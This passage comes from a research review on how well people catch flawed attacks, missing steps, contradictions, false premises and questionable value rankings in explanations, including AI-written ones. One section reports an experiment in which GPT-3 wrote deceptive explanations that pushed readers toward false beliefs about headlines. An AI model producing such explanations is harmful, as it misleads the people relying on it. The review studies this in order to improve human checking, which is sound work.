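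Anonymity between tasks is more worrying, because a reader sometimes has to violate it to catch a wrong attack. The flawed and clean medicine explanations share a diagram, so somebody who ranked the arguments identically in both would satisfy the principle and miss the error. The principle assumes that every attack in the graph is genuine, which a reader checking an explanation can't assume. The graph improved compliance with this principle more than with any other. Vesic and colleagues' results therefore show that better compliance doesn't necessarily mean better checking. They don't show that graphs hide errors, because none of the graphs in the study contained a wrong attack.

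Departing from maximality can also be reasonable. One task includes the claims that tennis players will be too tired if every tournament uses a longer format, and that the players' association should give young players more money. No other argument in the task attacks either claim, so maximality requires the top rating for both. Only 12 percent of the text-only group and 21 percent of the graph group gave it. Vesic and colleagues point out that people need not fully agree with an argument just because no other argument in the text attacks it.

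A much larger experiment found no benefit from graphs. Petrović, Teovanovic and colleagues (2024), in *Human Compliance with Normative Principles in Argumentation*, recruited 1,048 people, mostly in Britain, and gave each person one set of three arguments to rate from 1 to 5. In one set, the first argument was that it won't rain today, the attacking argument was that there are clouds, and the defending argument was that the clouds are cumulus, which don't produce rain. In the other, the first argument was that it doesn't matter whether you drink natural or laboratory-produced water, the attacking argument was that natural things are healthier, and the defending argument was that the two kinds of water are chemically identical. The water set was meant to provoke naturalness bias, a preference for whatever seems natural. Some participants in each condition also saw a graph.

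Participants complied with reinstatement if they rated the original claim above its attacker and no higher than the defender. Between 10.3 and 16.5 percent of participants in each of the four groups did so, and neither the graph nor the content made a significant difference. Someone choosing all three ratings at random would comply 16 percent of the time.

Participants' ratings followed a pattern. In the rain condition without a graph, they gave the original claim an average of 2.30, the attacker 3.16 and the defender 4.14. Petrović and colleagues suggest that the original claim scored badly because it was a bare statement, while the other two arguments offered reasons. If so, participants judged how well each argument was supported and paid little attention to what the attacks implied. Rahwan and colleagues had given every original argument a reason and asked how confident participants were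 in its conclusion, so the two experiments conflict less than they appear to from the headline figures.

Content did affect void precedence. The odds that a participant rated the defender above both other arguments were 71 percent lower in the water condition, mainly because the defender received lower ratings (without a graph, 3.67 against 4.14). Naturalness bias may explain this, or some readers may have doubted the defender's premise, since natural water usually contains minerals that purified water lacks. Those readers would have been scored as less rational even though they had reason to doubt the premise.

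Petrović and colleagues think the graph may have failed because their participants had no tutorial. This is plausible, particularly as participants spent an average of only 100 seconds on the whole study. But the two experiments also differed in their participants, in the number of tasks and partly in the principles they tested, and a programming error left Petrović and colleagues with groups ranging from 116 to 400 people. For now, it would be unwise to expect a graph to help readers who have not learned to read one.

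### Which arguments do people choose as an explanation?

In *Related Explanations in Formal Argumentation, an Empirical Study*, Scheffers, Bex and Borg (2024) showed participants an argumentation framework and asked them to select arguments from it to explain one of the others. The researchers compared these selections with two formal definitions of an explanation, both of which require its arguments to be related through a path of attacks. They concluded that both definitions were cognitively plausible, meaning roughly that they fit how people explain.

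*Relevant Explanations in Formal Argumentation, an Empirical Study*, a Utrecht thesis on a similar question, found that its 127 participants preferred small explanations made up of direct defenders. According to the thesis, the difficulty of the task may have affected the results.

Preferring direct defenders is sensible when the attacks are good. In the flawed medicine explanation, however, the verdict's direct defender is the remark about yesterday's dose, so people who explained the verdict in the usual way would give the faulty argument as the reason. Anyone who left it out might have noticed that it was irrelevant, or might just have preferred another argument. We cannot tell which from a list of selected arguments, so we can learn about how people use attacks from Scheffers and colleagues' results, but little about whether they question them.

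### Can people judge the attacks themselves?

Cramer and Guillaume (2018), in *Directionality of Attacks in Natural Language Argumentation*, studied whether undergraduates and experts in formal argumentation see a conflict between two arguments as running in one direction or both. One of their pairs has an argument that relies on a statement by the "European Phonetics Centre" and a second argument that the centre is not a serious institution and its publications cannot be trusted. The second argument undermines the first without being attacked in return.

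Cramer and Guillaume found that people systematically read certain kinds of conflict as one-way. Readers therefore have at least part of the skill needed to catch a reversed attack, one whose arrow points the wrong way. However, all the pairs they describe contain a real conflict, so the result doesn't show whether people notice when there is none.

Cramer and Guillaume's work also raises a doubt about the reinstatement experiments, from which they borrowed some arguments. Rahwan and colleagues intended the attack to run only one way, from "Cody is a rabbit, so he is not a bird" to "Cody is a bird, so he flies". But if Cody is a bird, he can't be a rabbit, so the second argument could equally attack the first. Cramer and Guillaume compared two formal systems that give different results in such cases, and people's answers fitted better with the one that treats the conflict as mutual. Bezou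 Vrakatseli and colleagues point out that this could explain why confidence in the original argument didn't fully recover. Participants who thought the attacking and defending arguments attacked each other would have had good reason to remain less confident in the original.

The control questions in the study by Vesic and colleagues asked participants more directly to match attacks to words. In one, Joe says he saw Sophie at the opera house at 8 pm, and Romana says there was a protest at the Eiffel Tower. Dick says that he was with Sophie on the Champs-Élysées at 8 pm and that Romana is a compulsive liar. Participants had to choose the correct graph from three. Just after the tutorial, about 75 percent chose correctly on questions of this kind, compared with the third expected from guessing.

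Of these results, this one comes closest to testing whether people can recognize wrong arrows, and a sizeable minority could not. The task was also easier than checking an explanation would be, because participants knew that two of the three graphs were wrong and could compare them side by side. Someone reading an explanation sees a single graph, has no particular reason to doubt it, and wants to know the verdict.

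### Why agreement with the theory is not detection

A formal theory calculates its answer from whatever attacks it is given, so its answer for the flawed medicine explanation is not to tell the daughter. Suppose an experimenter showed people this explanation and scored their answers against the theory's. The experimenter could encounter any of the four readers below.

| What the reader does | Verdict | Agrees with the theory? | Notices the wrong attack? |
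|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the remark and follows the diagram | Do not tell | Yes | No |
| Rejects the remark and works out what follows | Tell | No | Yes |
| Rejects the remark but keeps the verdict | Do not tell | Yes | Yes |
| Accepts the remark but thinks daughters should always know | Tell | No | No |

When an explanation contains a flawed attack, a careful reader will disagree with the theory, while one who follows the diagram without question will agree with it. When the attacks are sound, following the diagram gives the correct answer, so an experiment that uses only attacks the researchers consider sound will score both readers equally. High agreement in such an experiment shows that people can work out what follows from arguments and attacks they accept. Low agreement might mean that they can't, or that they had good reasons to reject some of them.

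### An experiment that would test detection

No experiment seems to have planted irrelevant or reversed attacks for people to find, but the materials would not be hard to make. Researchers could write a dozen or so short explanations, each in a clean version, one with an irrelevant attack and one with a reversed attack. The medicine case provides the first two. For the reversed version, the safety argument could include a cardiologist's warning that the clinic's old leaflet on missed doses is wrong, while the diagram shows the leaflet defeating the warning.

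Before the main experiment, a separate group should read the pairs of arguments without any arrows and judge whether either argument gives a reason against the other. Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues recommend this kind of check. The researchers would keep only the pairs on which nearly everyone agreed, so that unclear text could not explain a missed error.

After a short tutorial, each participant in the main experiment would read one version of each explanation, most of them without errors. Half would see only the text, and half would also see a graph. They would first give their own verdict, before any question alerted them to possible errors. Next they would say whether the explanation wrongly shows one argument defeating another and, if so, which one and why. The researchers would then remove the faulty attack and ask what the verdict should now be. This last question would measure how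 well people judge the error's effect on the verdict, even if they had missed the error.

The detection and false-alarm rates would give a d-prime for each kind of wrong attack, with and without the graph. If graphs mainly encourage people to follow arrows, the graph group should do better on the final question but have a lower d-prime. If graphs instead prompt people to check each link, the graph group should do better on both measures.

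## How often do people catch false premises, contradictions and missing steps?

Researchers have also planted errors in ordinary step-by-step written reasoning, which has no marked attacks or value priorities. The most informative of these experiments is about moral verdicts. It first appeared in November 2025, and the researchers have since revised it. Each of 800 American crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) saw a photograph, a short description of the situation, an AI model's step-by-step reasoning and the model's verdict on whether the conduct was morally wrong. Some participants read reasoning with no planted errors, while others read reasoning that lacked a step, contradicted itself or contained an invented detail.

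### Planting and checking the errors

The researchers first needed explanations without flaws, so they asked a language model that can read images to reason about each photograph using only what the picture and description showed, without skipping a needed step or contradicting itself. They then read all 800 results and replaced any that broke these rules. Working independently, the checkers agreed on 96.6 percent of the results. Most of their disagreements were about whether a step was missing, even though they were looking for missing steps.

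The researchers used a model to assess how much the verdict depended on each sentence, then chose an important sentence in which to plant an error. They created omissions by deleting the sentence and smoothing the transition, and contradictions by reversing its main claim so that it clashed with an earlier step. They created invented details by adding something plausible that neither the picture nor the description supported. They then used a model to check that each explanation contained only the intended error, and two people checked a sample of 120.

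In a further check, an automatic tool scored the deletions high for missing steps and very low for inconsistency. It detected both problems in the planted contradictions, probably because reversing a step also removes the support it gave to the verdict. Readers therefore had two possible clues to a contradiction but only one to an omission.

Participants answered yes or no to whether they detected an error in the reasoning. They also rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they trusted the response. They could add a comment but didn't have to identify the error, so anyone who answered yes because they imagined a different error was counted as having caught the real one. The question also alerted participants to a possible error, a warning that people reading an explanation from a bank or a hospital don't usually get. For both reasons, the study probably overstates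 how many people would find these errors unprompted.

### What people flagged

The table gives the share of people who flagged each version. The last two columns are calculated from those shares using the bell-curve model behind d-prime. The final column is the chance that a reader shown one flawed and one clean explanation would identify the flawed one. This chance equals the area under the standard normal curve to the left of d′/√2.

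| Explanation | Share flagged | d-prime | Correct choice from a pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5% | | |
| Omission | 39.4% | 0.75 | 70% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 1.51 | 86% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 1.44 | 85% |

About three in ten people missed a contradiction, a third missed an invented detail and six in ten missed an omission. D-prime, which measures how well people told flawed explanations from clean ones and accounts for the 15.5 percent who flagged clean explanations, was about half as high for omissions as for contradictions. Picking correctly from a pair 70 percent of the time is better than the 50 percent expected from guessing, but too low to rely on readers to find gaps.

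All three d-primes use the same false-alarm rate, so they rank the errors in the same order as the detection rates. Each person judged only one explanation, so the d-primes describe the group rather than a typical reader. Pooling people who differ in how readily they flag explanations usually lowers d-prime a little.

### Why missing steps are hard to notice

Readers can catch a contradiction by comparing two sentences, and an invented detail by checking a sentence against the picture. When something is omitted, the remaining text still reads smoothly, so readers have to work out what the argument needs and then notice that part of it is missing.

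The researchers warn that some of the omitted steps may have seemed too obvious to state. People often leave premises unstated, and philosophers call such an argument an enthymeme. For example, "He missed his heart medicine, so his daughter should know" doesn't say that missing the medicine is dangerous, but few people would call it flawed. A participant who silently supplied the missing step may have understood the explanation, yet the study would count this as a missed error.

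This could account for part of the gap between omissions and the other errors. The problem remains even when the omitted sentences mattered to the verdict, because a premise can be both essential and obvious. But when the researchers repeated their analysis of misplaced reliance without the borderline omissions, omissions still stood out. They also point out that readers who fill a gap may never ask whether the premise they supplied is true. For example, someone who reads that the father missed "his tablet" may assume it was his heart medicine, or that it was unimportant, and carry on reading.

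AI models had similar trouble. The researchers gave the explanations to six models that can read images and asked them roughly what they had asked people. The models caught 30 to 68 percent of omissions, compared with 70 to 94 percent of contradictions. The wording of the question made a large difference in a separate test of three prompts:

| What the prompt told the model | Omissions flagged | Clean explanations flagged | d-prime |
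|---|---|---|---|
| To look for any factual or logical error | 31% | 20% | 0.35 |
| What omissions, contradictions and invented details are | 79% | 20% | 1.65 |
| Also to check for a missing premise | 90% | 50% | 1.28 |

Defining the errors helped the model separate omissions from clean explanations. Telling it to look for missing premises made it flag more omissions but also many more clean explanations, so d-prime fell. It also caught fewer contradictions (82 percent, down from 98) and invented details (80 percent, down from 99). People might also catch more omissions if told what an omission was, but the study did not test this.

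### How the verdict affects flagging

The researchers also varied whether the verdict matched the photograph's label in the public dataset it came from. The label records what most annotators thought, so "correct" here means only that the verdict agrees with them. The flagging rates in this table come from the study, and the d-primes are calculated from those rates.

| Explanation | Flagged, correct verdict | d-prime | Flagged, incorrect verdict | d-prime |
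|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4% | | 27% | |
| Omission | 31% | 1.25 | 48% | 0.56 |
| Contradiction | 55% | 1.88 | 82% | 1.53 |
| Invented detail | 51% | 1.78 | 78% | 1.39 |

When the verdict was incorrect, people flagged more explanations, both flawed and clean. They caught 82 percent of contradictions instead of 55 percent. Flags rose by 17 to 27 percentage points for flawed explanations and by 23 points for clean ones, and all three d-primes were lower. This is roughly what we would expect if people who dislike a verdict become readier to say that something is wrong, without getting better at finding what it is.

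The size of the fall in d-prime is uncertain. With roughly 100 people in each group, the 4 percent false-alarm rate comes from about four people, and a few more or fewer would change the d-primes noticeably. Some of the 27 percent may also have had a genuine objection, because a clean explanation of an incorrect verdict has no missing step, contradiction or invented detail, but a reader who thinks the verdict is wrong might reasonably suspect that the explanation gives too much weight to something.

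Trust followed the verdict more closely than the reasoning. On the seven-point scale, people gave an average trust rating of 3.10 to explanations that contradicted themselves but reached a correct verdict, and 1.97 to explanations without flaws that reached an incorrect one. For contestability, readers who agree with the verdict are the worrying case. When the verdict was correct, which most participants agreed it was, people flagged about half of the contradictions and fewer than a third of the omissions.

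### Confident wording

The researchers hedged some versions of the explanations with words such as "might", made others confident with words such as "definitely", and left the rest neutral. The versions differed in length by only a word or two on average. People flagged 50.4 percent of the hedged explanations, 47.0 percent of the neutral ones and 40.5 percent of the confident ones. Agreement and trust barely changed. The researchers conclude that a confident tone makes people less likely to detect errors without making them trust the explanation more.

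The evidence for poorer detection is weaker than it looks. The paper presents the three tone percentages as averages over the three kinds of error, but they average about 46 percent, while the detection rates for the three errors average 58 percent. Including the clean explanations lowers the 58 percent average to 47.5 percent, so the tone figures probably include flags on clean explanations. If confident wording reduced those flags too, some of the effect would come from participants being less willing to object to any explanation. A separate d-prime for each tone would show how much.

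People raise fewer objections, including valid ones, when an explanation is worded confidently. The researchers report that this effect was strongest for omissions. This may be because a reader who only vaguely senses that something is missing is easier to reassure than one who can point to two conflicting sentences.

### Reliance after a missed error

People who missed a planted error agreed with the verdict and trusted the response about as much as people did when the explanation had no planted error. Their average ratings were 4.08 for agreement and 3.12 for trust, not significantly different from the 4.21 and 3.23 given for clean explanations. People who flagged the error gave lower ratings, averaging 3.30 for agreement and 1.99 for trust.

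Noticing an error probably lowers trust, but the researchers couldn't randomly assign people to notice errors. The results for incorrect verdicts suggest that some participants may have rejected the verdict first and then said yes when asked about errors.

The researchers also counted people who missed an error and still rated their agreement or trust at 5 or more. They made up 27.5 percent of those who read an explanation with an omission, 14.5 percent for contradictions and 13.0 percent for invented details. As a share of only the people who missed each kind of error, that works out to 45, 47 and 39 percent. On these numbers, omissions cause more misplaced reliance mainly because more people miss them, not because people find incomplete explanations especially convincing.

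The exact figures are uncertain, however, because an appendix to the paper puts misplaced reliance after omissions at 42 percent for correct verdicts and 35 percent for incorrect ones, which cannot average to 27.5 percent. The safer conclusion is that misplaced reliance was much more common after omissions than after the other errors, since both sets of figures show this.

### False premises that readers can check, and those they can't

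Participants in the moral-verdict study could catch an invented detail by looking at the photograph. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, also planted errors that readers could check on the screen. They recruited 50 people through university classes and gave them arithmetic, logic and factual reasoning problems with answers written by a language model. Some answers contained a wrong calculation or a premise that contradicted the problem or an earlier step, and participants had to select the faulty step.

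Lim and colleagues found that when the answer was a plain sequence of steps, participants located 95.5 percent of the errors and wrongly reported an error in 7.7 percent of clean answers. When the answer first set out a general template and then filled it in, they located only 52.2 percent of the errors and raised false alarms on 17.4 percent of clean answers. Each percentage comes from only about two dozen readings. Each participant also read six answers to the same problem, some flawed and some clean. Someone who had just read a correct calculation could notice that the next answer gave a different number, so comparing answers may partly explain the 95.5 percent. The researchers planted no omissions, although "missing reasoning step" was one of the options for classifying an error.

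Most false premises in real explanations are harder to check, like the claim that the father's tablet was only a vitamin. An experiment on news headlines comes closer to this situation. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) asked 589 Americans to rate 20 headlines each from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, an AI system labeled the headline true or false, and participants could revise their answer. About half the participants got only this label, and the rest also got an explanation written by GPT-3, an older language model. Some labels were wrong, and their explanations argued for the wrong answer.

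The table shows the average belief implied by the study's regression, a statistical model of how each kind of feedback related to the ratings.

| Feedback | Belief in false headlines | Belief in true headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 1.68 | 3.62 |
| Correct label and explanation | 1.61 | 3.77 |
| Wrong label | 2.39 | 2.61 |
| Wrong label and explanation | 2.64 | 2.36 |

The wrong label caused most of the shift in belief away from the truth. Adding a deceptive explanation moved belief another 0.25 points in the same direction for both kinds of headline. Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, though people who already leaned towards the truth had less room to move towards it.

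People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were no better at resisting the deceptive explanations. They believed false headlines slightly less than other people did when the labels were correct and came without an explanation, but this advantage almost disappeared when the labels were wrong and came with one. Participants rated their own knowledge, so some may have known less than they thought.

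### When the conclusion doesn't follow

Danry and colleagues also sorted the explanations by logic. They called an explanation valid if the label had to be right whenever the explanation was true, and invalid if the label could still be wrong. A valid explanation of a wrong label must therefore contain a false premise. An invalid explanation can be true and still not establish the label, rather like the remark about yesterday's dose.

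When explanations were valid, wrongly labelling a false headline raised belief in it by 0.92 points compared with labelling it correctly. When explanations were invalid, the rise was 0.57 points, a statistically significant difference of 0.35. For true headlines, a wrong label lowered belief by about 1.2 points whether or not the explanation was valid. A parallel experiment with trivia statements also found no significant difference between valid and invalid explanations.

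The paper's discussion goes further and states that invalid deceptive explanations of false headlines had no effect on people, but its own regression implies a rise of 0.57 points. The sizes of these effects are also somewhat uncertain, because according to the text the analysis covered only people who read explanations, while the table of results lists all 11,780 ratings.

A weaker effect is only partial evidence that people detected the bad logic. The fall from 0.92 to 0.57, about 38 percent, could mean that 38 percent of readers saw the flaw and ignored the explanation, while the rest believed it fully. It could equally mean that nobody identified a flaw but everyone found the invalid explanations 38 percent less convincing, perhaps because they seemed vague. Both would give the same average, but only in the first case could anyone explain what was wrong and contest the label on that basis.

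Other details of the experiment also leave the cause uncertain. Each headline had only one deceptive explanation, so the valid and invalid ones were about different headlines, and some headlines may have been harder to make believable. If readers recognized bad logic, they should also have discounted honest explanations that contained it, but invalid logic had no significant effect on those explanations. Participants weren't asked whether the reasoning was flawed, so the experiment gives neither a detection rate nor a false-alarm rate.

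### Saying what the flaw is

Earlier work on a question-answering system shows that a yes-or-no answer can leave out a lot. In *Causal Perception in Question-Answering Systems*, Law, Lo and colleagues (2021) showed 200 crowdworkers nine answers to questions such as why Mississippi has a high poverty rate. Each answer suggested one possible cause, such as low employment, that was strongly correlated with the outcome across American states. Three answers were plausible, three were hard to judge, and three were implausible, including one that linked few deaths in car crashes to high maths scores.

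When asked, 97 participants said they had noticed a flaw in the system's reasoning. About 68 of them said that some answers made no sense. Only 15 said that the system confused correlation with causation, which is 15.5 percent of those who reported a flaw and 7.5 percent of all participants. A quarter of all participants had seen a warning beside each answer that correlation is not causation, but the share who named this flaw did not differ significantly between displays.

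Law and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 200 new people and nine plausible answers. The system still inferred cause from correlation every time, but only 35 people reported a flaw, and only seven of them named this one. Participants in the first experiment therefore seem to have objected mostly to the odd conclusions. This fits the moral-verdict study, in which people flagged more when they disagreed with the verdict. Ten of the 35 said that the system had considered only one factor, so a few people noticed an omission without prompting.

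The study shows that many people who report a flaw mean something quite different from the flaw a researcher would name. The 97 and the 35 are not detection rates in the sense used for planted errors, because every answer had the same weakness and there was no clean version to compare it with. The answers also said only that something "may be a factor", which a reader could reasonably think was cautious enough.

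### What carries over to explicit attacks and values

All four studies used ordinary written reasoning or short explanations, and none showed participants a formal argument structure. The tendency to judge reasoning by its conclusion probably applies to formal structures too, because it depends more on whether readers agree with the conclusion than on how the explanation is laid out. Someone who wants the father's privacy respected is likely to be less critical of an argument for "do not tell", with or without a diagram.

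The 69 percent detection rate for contradictions is less useful. In an argumentative explanation, two contradictory arguments should already attack each other, so a solver won't accept both. Readers would need to spot the contradiction themselves only if somebody had left out the attack. That might be harder than it was in the moral-verdict study, since the two arguments could be in different branches of a diagram.

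Omissions might also be harder to catch. In the moral-verdict study, researchers deleted a step that supported the verdict, so an attentive reader could notice that the remaining steps didn't quite lead to it. The omission in the medicine case removes the argument against the verdict, leaving a complete argument for privacy with no gap between its steps. But an argumentative explanation is supposed to show objections, so a reader who sees none might wonder why. We can't tell from these results which effect would be stronger.

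The closest evidence on wrong attacks is that invalid explanations had a weaker effect on belief in false headlines. That experiment concerned whether an explanation supports a label. Participants didn't have to judge a relation between two arguments, as they would with a wrong attack, or consider reinstatement, which may change how the attack affects the verdict.

None of the studies showed participants a ranking of values or planted a questionable one. Some participants in the moral-verdict study may have objected to a verdict because they would have ranked the values differently. They could express this only through the agreement and trust ratings or an optional comment. If they reported an error in an explanation that had no planted error, the study counted their objection as a false alarm.

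## Do people notice questionable value priorities?

In the medicine case, there is no agreed answer on whether safety or privacy should come first. If an experimenter planted the reversed ranking as an error, the number of objections would depend partly on how many readers shared the experimenter's values.

Researchers can test whether people notice a questionable value ranking by choosing a standard to check it against: the ranking the system really used, one the researchers assign to participants, or the participants' own. Depending on the standard, a participant may have to work out that the assistant put privacy first, notice that this breaks a care service's policy of putting safety first, or notice that they themselves would have put safety first. A participant can succeed at one of these tasks and fail at another, for example by seeing which value came first without asking whether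 they agree.

The experiments on these tasks used short explanations, surveys and advice in ordinary language, not formal argument structures with an explicit ranking of values.

### Working out a system's priorities

*Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* (Krarup, Lindner and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people could infer a robot's moral principle from one example. Participants read about a man who could pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley away from five people and onto a track where it would kill one. They then read the robot's judgment, which followed one of three principles.

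| Principle | The robot's judgment about the lever | What the principle implies on the bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Pulling it is permissible, because saving five lives is better than saving one | Push |
| Deontological | Pulling it is permissible, because pulling a lever is not inherently bad | Do not push |
| Do no harm | Pulling it is impermissible, because the man's action would cause a death | Do not push |

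The utilitarian principle in effect ranks saving more lives above not causing a death, and the do-no-harm principle does the opposite, so both work much like value priorities. About half the participants read a contrastive version, which also included a judgment of the alternative (leaving the lever alone).

Everyone then read a second dilemma, in which the man can save the five only by pushing someone off a bridge into the trolley's path. Participants rated how likely the robot was to judge pushing ethical, refraining ethical, both, or neither. Krarup and colleagues told them to set aside their own moral views. The researchers recruited 300 people and analysed responses from 245, excluding those who finished in under three minutes or took more than thirty.

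People who had read the utilitarian explanation thought the robot more likely to approve of pushing, and less likely to approve of refraining, than people who had read either of the other explanations. The utilitarian and deontological robots had both allowed the man to pull the lever, so these two groups must have used the robot's reason, and not just its verdict, to predict its judgment about the bridge. The contrastive versions made no significant difference.

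Krarup and colleagues also conclude that participants did not rely on their own moral views, but this is harder to accept for two of the three principles, the deontological and do-no-harm ones. *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023) cites research in which most people disapproved of pushing, so someone who ignored the explanation and answered from personal conviction would usually have been right. These two principles also give the same answer on the bridge, so the ratings can't show whether people could tell them apart.

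The ratings also suggest some misunderstanding. The other two groups generally gave higher ratings than the utilitarian group to the prediction that neither option was ethical. By the paper's definitions, that prediction is wrong for both groups' principles, because a man who does nothing performs no bad act and causes no death. Some readers may have learned which actions the robot's principle forbids but not which it allows. Krarup and colleagues did not report the share of correct predictions or ask how confident people were, so it is hard to tell how common such mistakes were.

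### Comparing a decision with assigned priorities

In the medicine case, an inspector might have to check the assistant's decision against the care service's policy, regardless of the inspector's own views. Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2020), in *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*, gave people a similar task involving a delivery robot that had to choose a route through a building, trading off travel time, collisions and intrusion into private areas. Each participant received a list of costs, such as one dollar per second of travel time, and judged whether the robot's route was the best available at those costs. In half of the scenarios it was, and in the rest the robot had planned its route with different priorities.

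Sukkerd and colleagues recruited 106 online workers and kept 99, who each judged three scenarios and rated their confidence from 0 to 4. The control group saw the robot's route on a map, with its expected time, collisions and intrusiveness. The other group also saw an explanation with one to three alternative routes. The robot described what each alternative would improve and worsen, and said the improvement was not worth the loss.

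The paper reports odds rather than percentages of correct answers, so the percentages below are those its regression implies for a typical participant and scenario. For d-prime, rejecting a route counts as flagging it, and a route planned with different priorities counts as flawed.

| | Control group | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when the robot's priorities matched | 68% | 89% |
| Correct when they did not match | 44% | 75% |
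| d-prime | 0.30 | 1.89 |
| Average confidence (0 to 4) | 2.8 | 3.2 |

Without an explanation, people could barely tell matched from mismatched priorities, and with one they did fairly well. This is the best evidence in this area that an explanation can help people detect a wrong priority. The size of the benefit is less certain, because the 95 percent confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from about 2 to 7 and the regression assumes that explanations helped equally with matched and mismatched routes. Correct answers rose from 44 to 75 percent, so people with explanations were about 1.7 times as likely to be correct. Sukkerd and colleagues describe them as 3.8 times more likely, but that figure is the odds ratio.

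Participants were almost equally confident whether or not the priorities matched. The control group misjudged more than half of the mismatched routes but felt no less sure about them than about the others. A system that asked users to object only when they felt unsure would therefore miss many of these cases.

The explanations may have helped mainly by showing participants alternative routes. Participants could use a calculator, so anyone who saw another route's time, collisions and intrusiveness could calculate how it compared overall with the chosen route. The control group had to find a better route on the map first. An argumentative explanation might offer similar help, because each alternative is an argument against the decision, and whether that argument succeeds depends on the robot's priorities. The care assistant could say that telling the daughter would have made her father safer,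 but that it judged the loss of his privacy too great, so a reader would know which judgment to dispute.

However, safety and privacy don't come with set costs like those assigned in the task. Those costs let workers calculate a right answer, and workers had to pass a test on applying such costs before they took part. Someone comparing the assistant's ranking with a policy that says only "safety comes first" would have much less information to judge it by.

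### Recognizing one's own values

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tested whether people notice when a survey form shows them holding the opposite of a moral view they have just expressed. They asked 160 people in a park to rate, from 1 to 9, how much they agreed with 12 statements. Half rated statements of general principle, and half rated statements about current issues, such as whether the state should monitor e-mail to fight crime and terrorism. The researchers then asked each person to read three of their answers aloud and explain them.

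By then, a trick with a hidden slip of paper had reversed the meaning of two of the three statements but left the ratings unchanged. Someone who had agreed that surveillance should be forbidden now seemed to have agreed that it should be permitted. One of the reversed principles was a value priority, about whether a society should put people's personal integrity above their welfare, which is similar to the conflict between privacy and safety in the medicine case.

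| Statements | Noticed while reading | Reported only afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| General principles | 33.8% | 10.6% | 44.4% |
| Current issues | 48.6% | 1.4% | 50.0% |

Participants therefore missed at least half of the reversals, and 69 percent missed at least one of their two. Based on ratings of the transcripts by three people who did not know the original answers, 53 percent of participants argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original position at least once. People noticed reversals at similar rates across the statements, including the one about integrity and welfare.

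To make objecting easy, the researchers set no time limit, took no side, and gave people several chances afterwards to report that something had seemed wrong. Those who noticed a reversal said they must have misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale. Almost nobody suspected the form. In a real dispute, people who blame themselves in this way might correct their own answers without challenging the system.

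This failure to notice that someone has switched one's choice is called choice blindness. Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) also found it in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, where they altered people's answers to a political survey before a Swedish general election. Participants detected no more than 22 percent of the changes.

*A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) describes two versions of an experiment run before an Argentine presidential election. In face-to-face interviews, 56 people detected 40 percent of 131 altered answers. Online, 2,472 people each saw four of their answers again, two of them altered, and could ask to change any of them. They asked to change 45 percent of the altered answers and about 7 percent of the unaltered ones.

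The 7 percent serves as a false-alarm rate, which the Swedish moral survey lacked. The two online figures imply a d-prime of about 1.35, not far below the 1.51 for contradictions in the moral-verdict study. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because the website always moved an altered answer to a mild position just across the midpoint of the scale and left unaltered answers as strong as people had made them. Some participants may have objected to looking lukewarm rather than to being on the wrong side.

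Participants also seemed to notice more than they reported. When people accepted an altered answer, their average confidence in it was 74 out of 100, compared with 80 for unaltered answers of similar strength. Rieznik and colleagues call this unconscious detection. The lower confidence suggests that some people had doubts, but it doesn't show whether they knew why.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, found a larger gap between noticing and objecting in a task that did not involve personal values. Fifty online workers chose the better of two AI-written replies and explained their choices. On four of the 20 trials, they saw the reply they had rejected, presented as the one they had chosen. They pointed out only 9 percent of these swaps in their explanations. Yet 40 percent of the workers showed some awareness of the manipulation, and nine of those who described it in a questionnaire afterwards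 had not objected to any swap. Paid workers may have little reason to dispute what they are told about their own answers, and the same could be true of people dealing with a bank or a hospital.

All these experiments present the reversed view as the participant's own, whereas an argumentative explanation presents the ranking as the system's. People may find it easier to reject somebody else's ranking. But participants in the moral survey had stated their views only minutes earlier, while many readers of an explanation will never have thought about which value they put first.

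### Following moral advice

Experiments on advice come closer to this situation, because the moral view openly comes from someone else. Krügel and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT whether to sacrifice one person to save five and got contradictory answers. They showed participants one of these answers with a trolley dilemma and asked what was right. In the bridge version, most participants agreed with whichever answer they had seen, even when they knew it came from a chatbot.

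Afterwards, 80 percent said they would have made the same judgment without the advice. Many of them must have been wrong, because the judgments people said they would have made still depended on which advice they had read. Researchers can't find out whether people noticed a value that differed from their own simply by asking whether it affected them.

ChatGPT gave reasons for its answers, which might have persuaded people to change their minds. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025) tested this by removing the reasons for half of the participants. The study used only the bridge dilemma, attributed the advice either to ChatGPT or to an unnamed "moral advisor", and analysed 1,269 responses. The table shows how many people thought pushing was right.

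| Source and form of advice | Advised to push | Advised not to push |
|---|---|---|
| Moral advisor, with reasons | 75% | 18% |
| Moral advisor, without reasons | 78% | 19% |
| ChatGPT, with reasons | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, without reasons | 77% | 23% |

The researchers assigned the advice at random, so people in the two columns should have had similar values. The smallest gap, 43 percentage points, suggests that at least four in ten people would have given the opposite answer if they had read the opposite advice. Removing the reasons made no significant difference, but each percentage comes from only about 150 people, so the study could have missed a small effect.

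People rated the advice as more plausible when it included reasons (3.95 against 3.29 out of 6 for ChatGPT), but they were no more likely to follow it. Krügel and colleagues think that people welcome any way out of a painful dilemma and then persuade themselves that the advice made sense. If so, readers may call an explanation's value priority plausible because they went along with it, not because they compared it with their own priorities.

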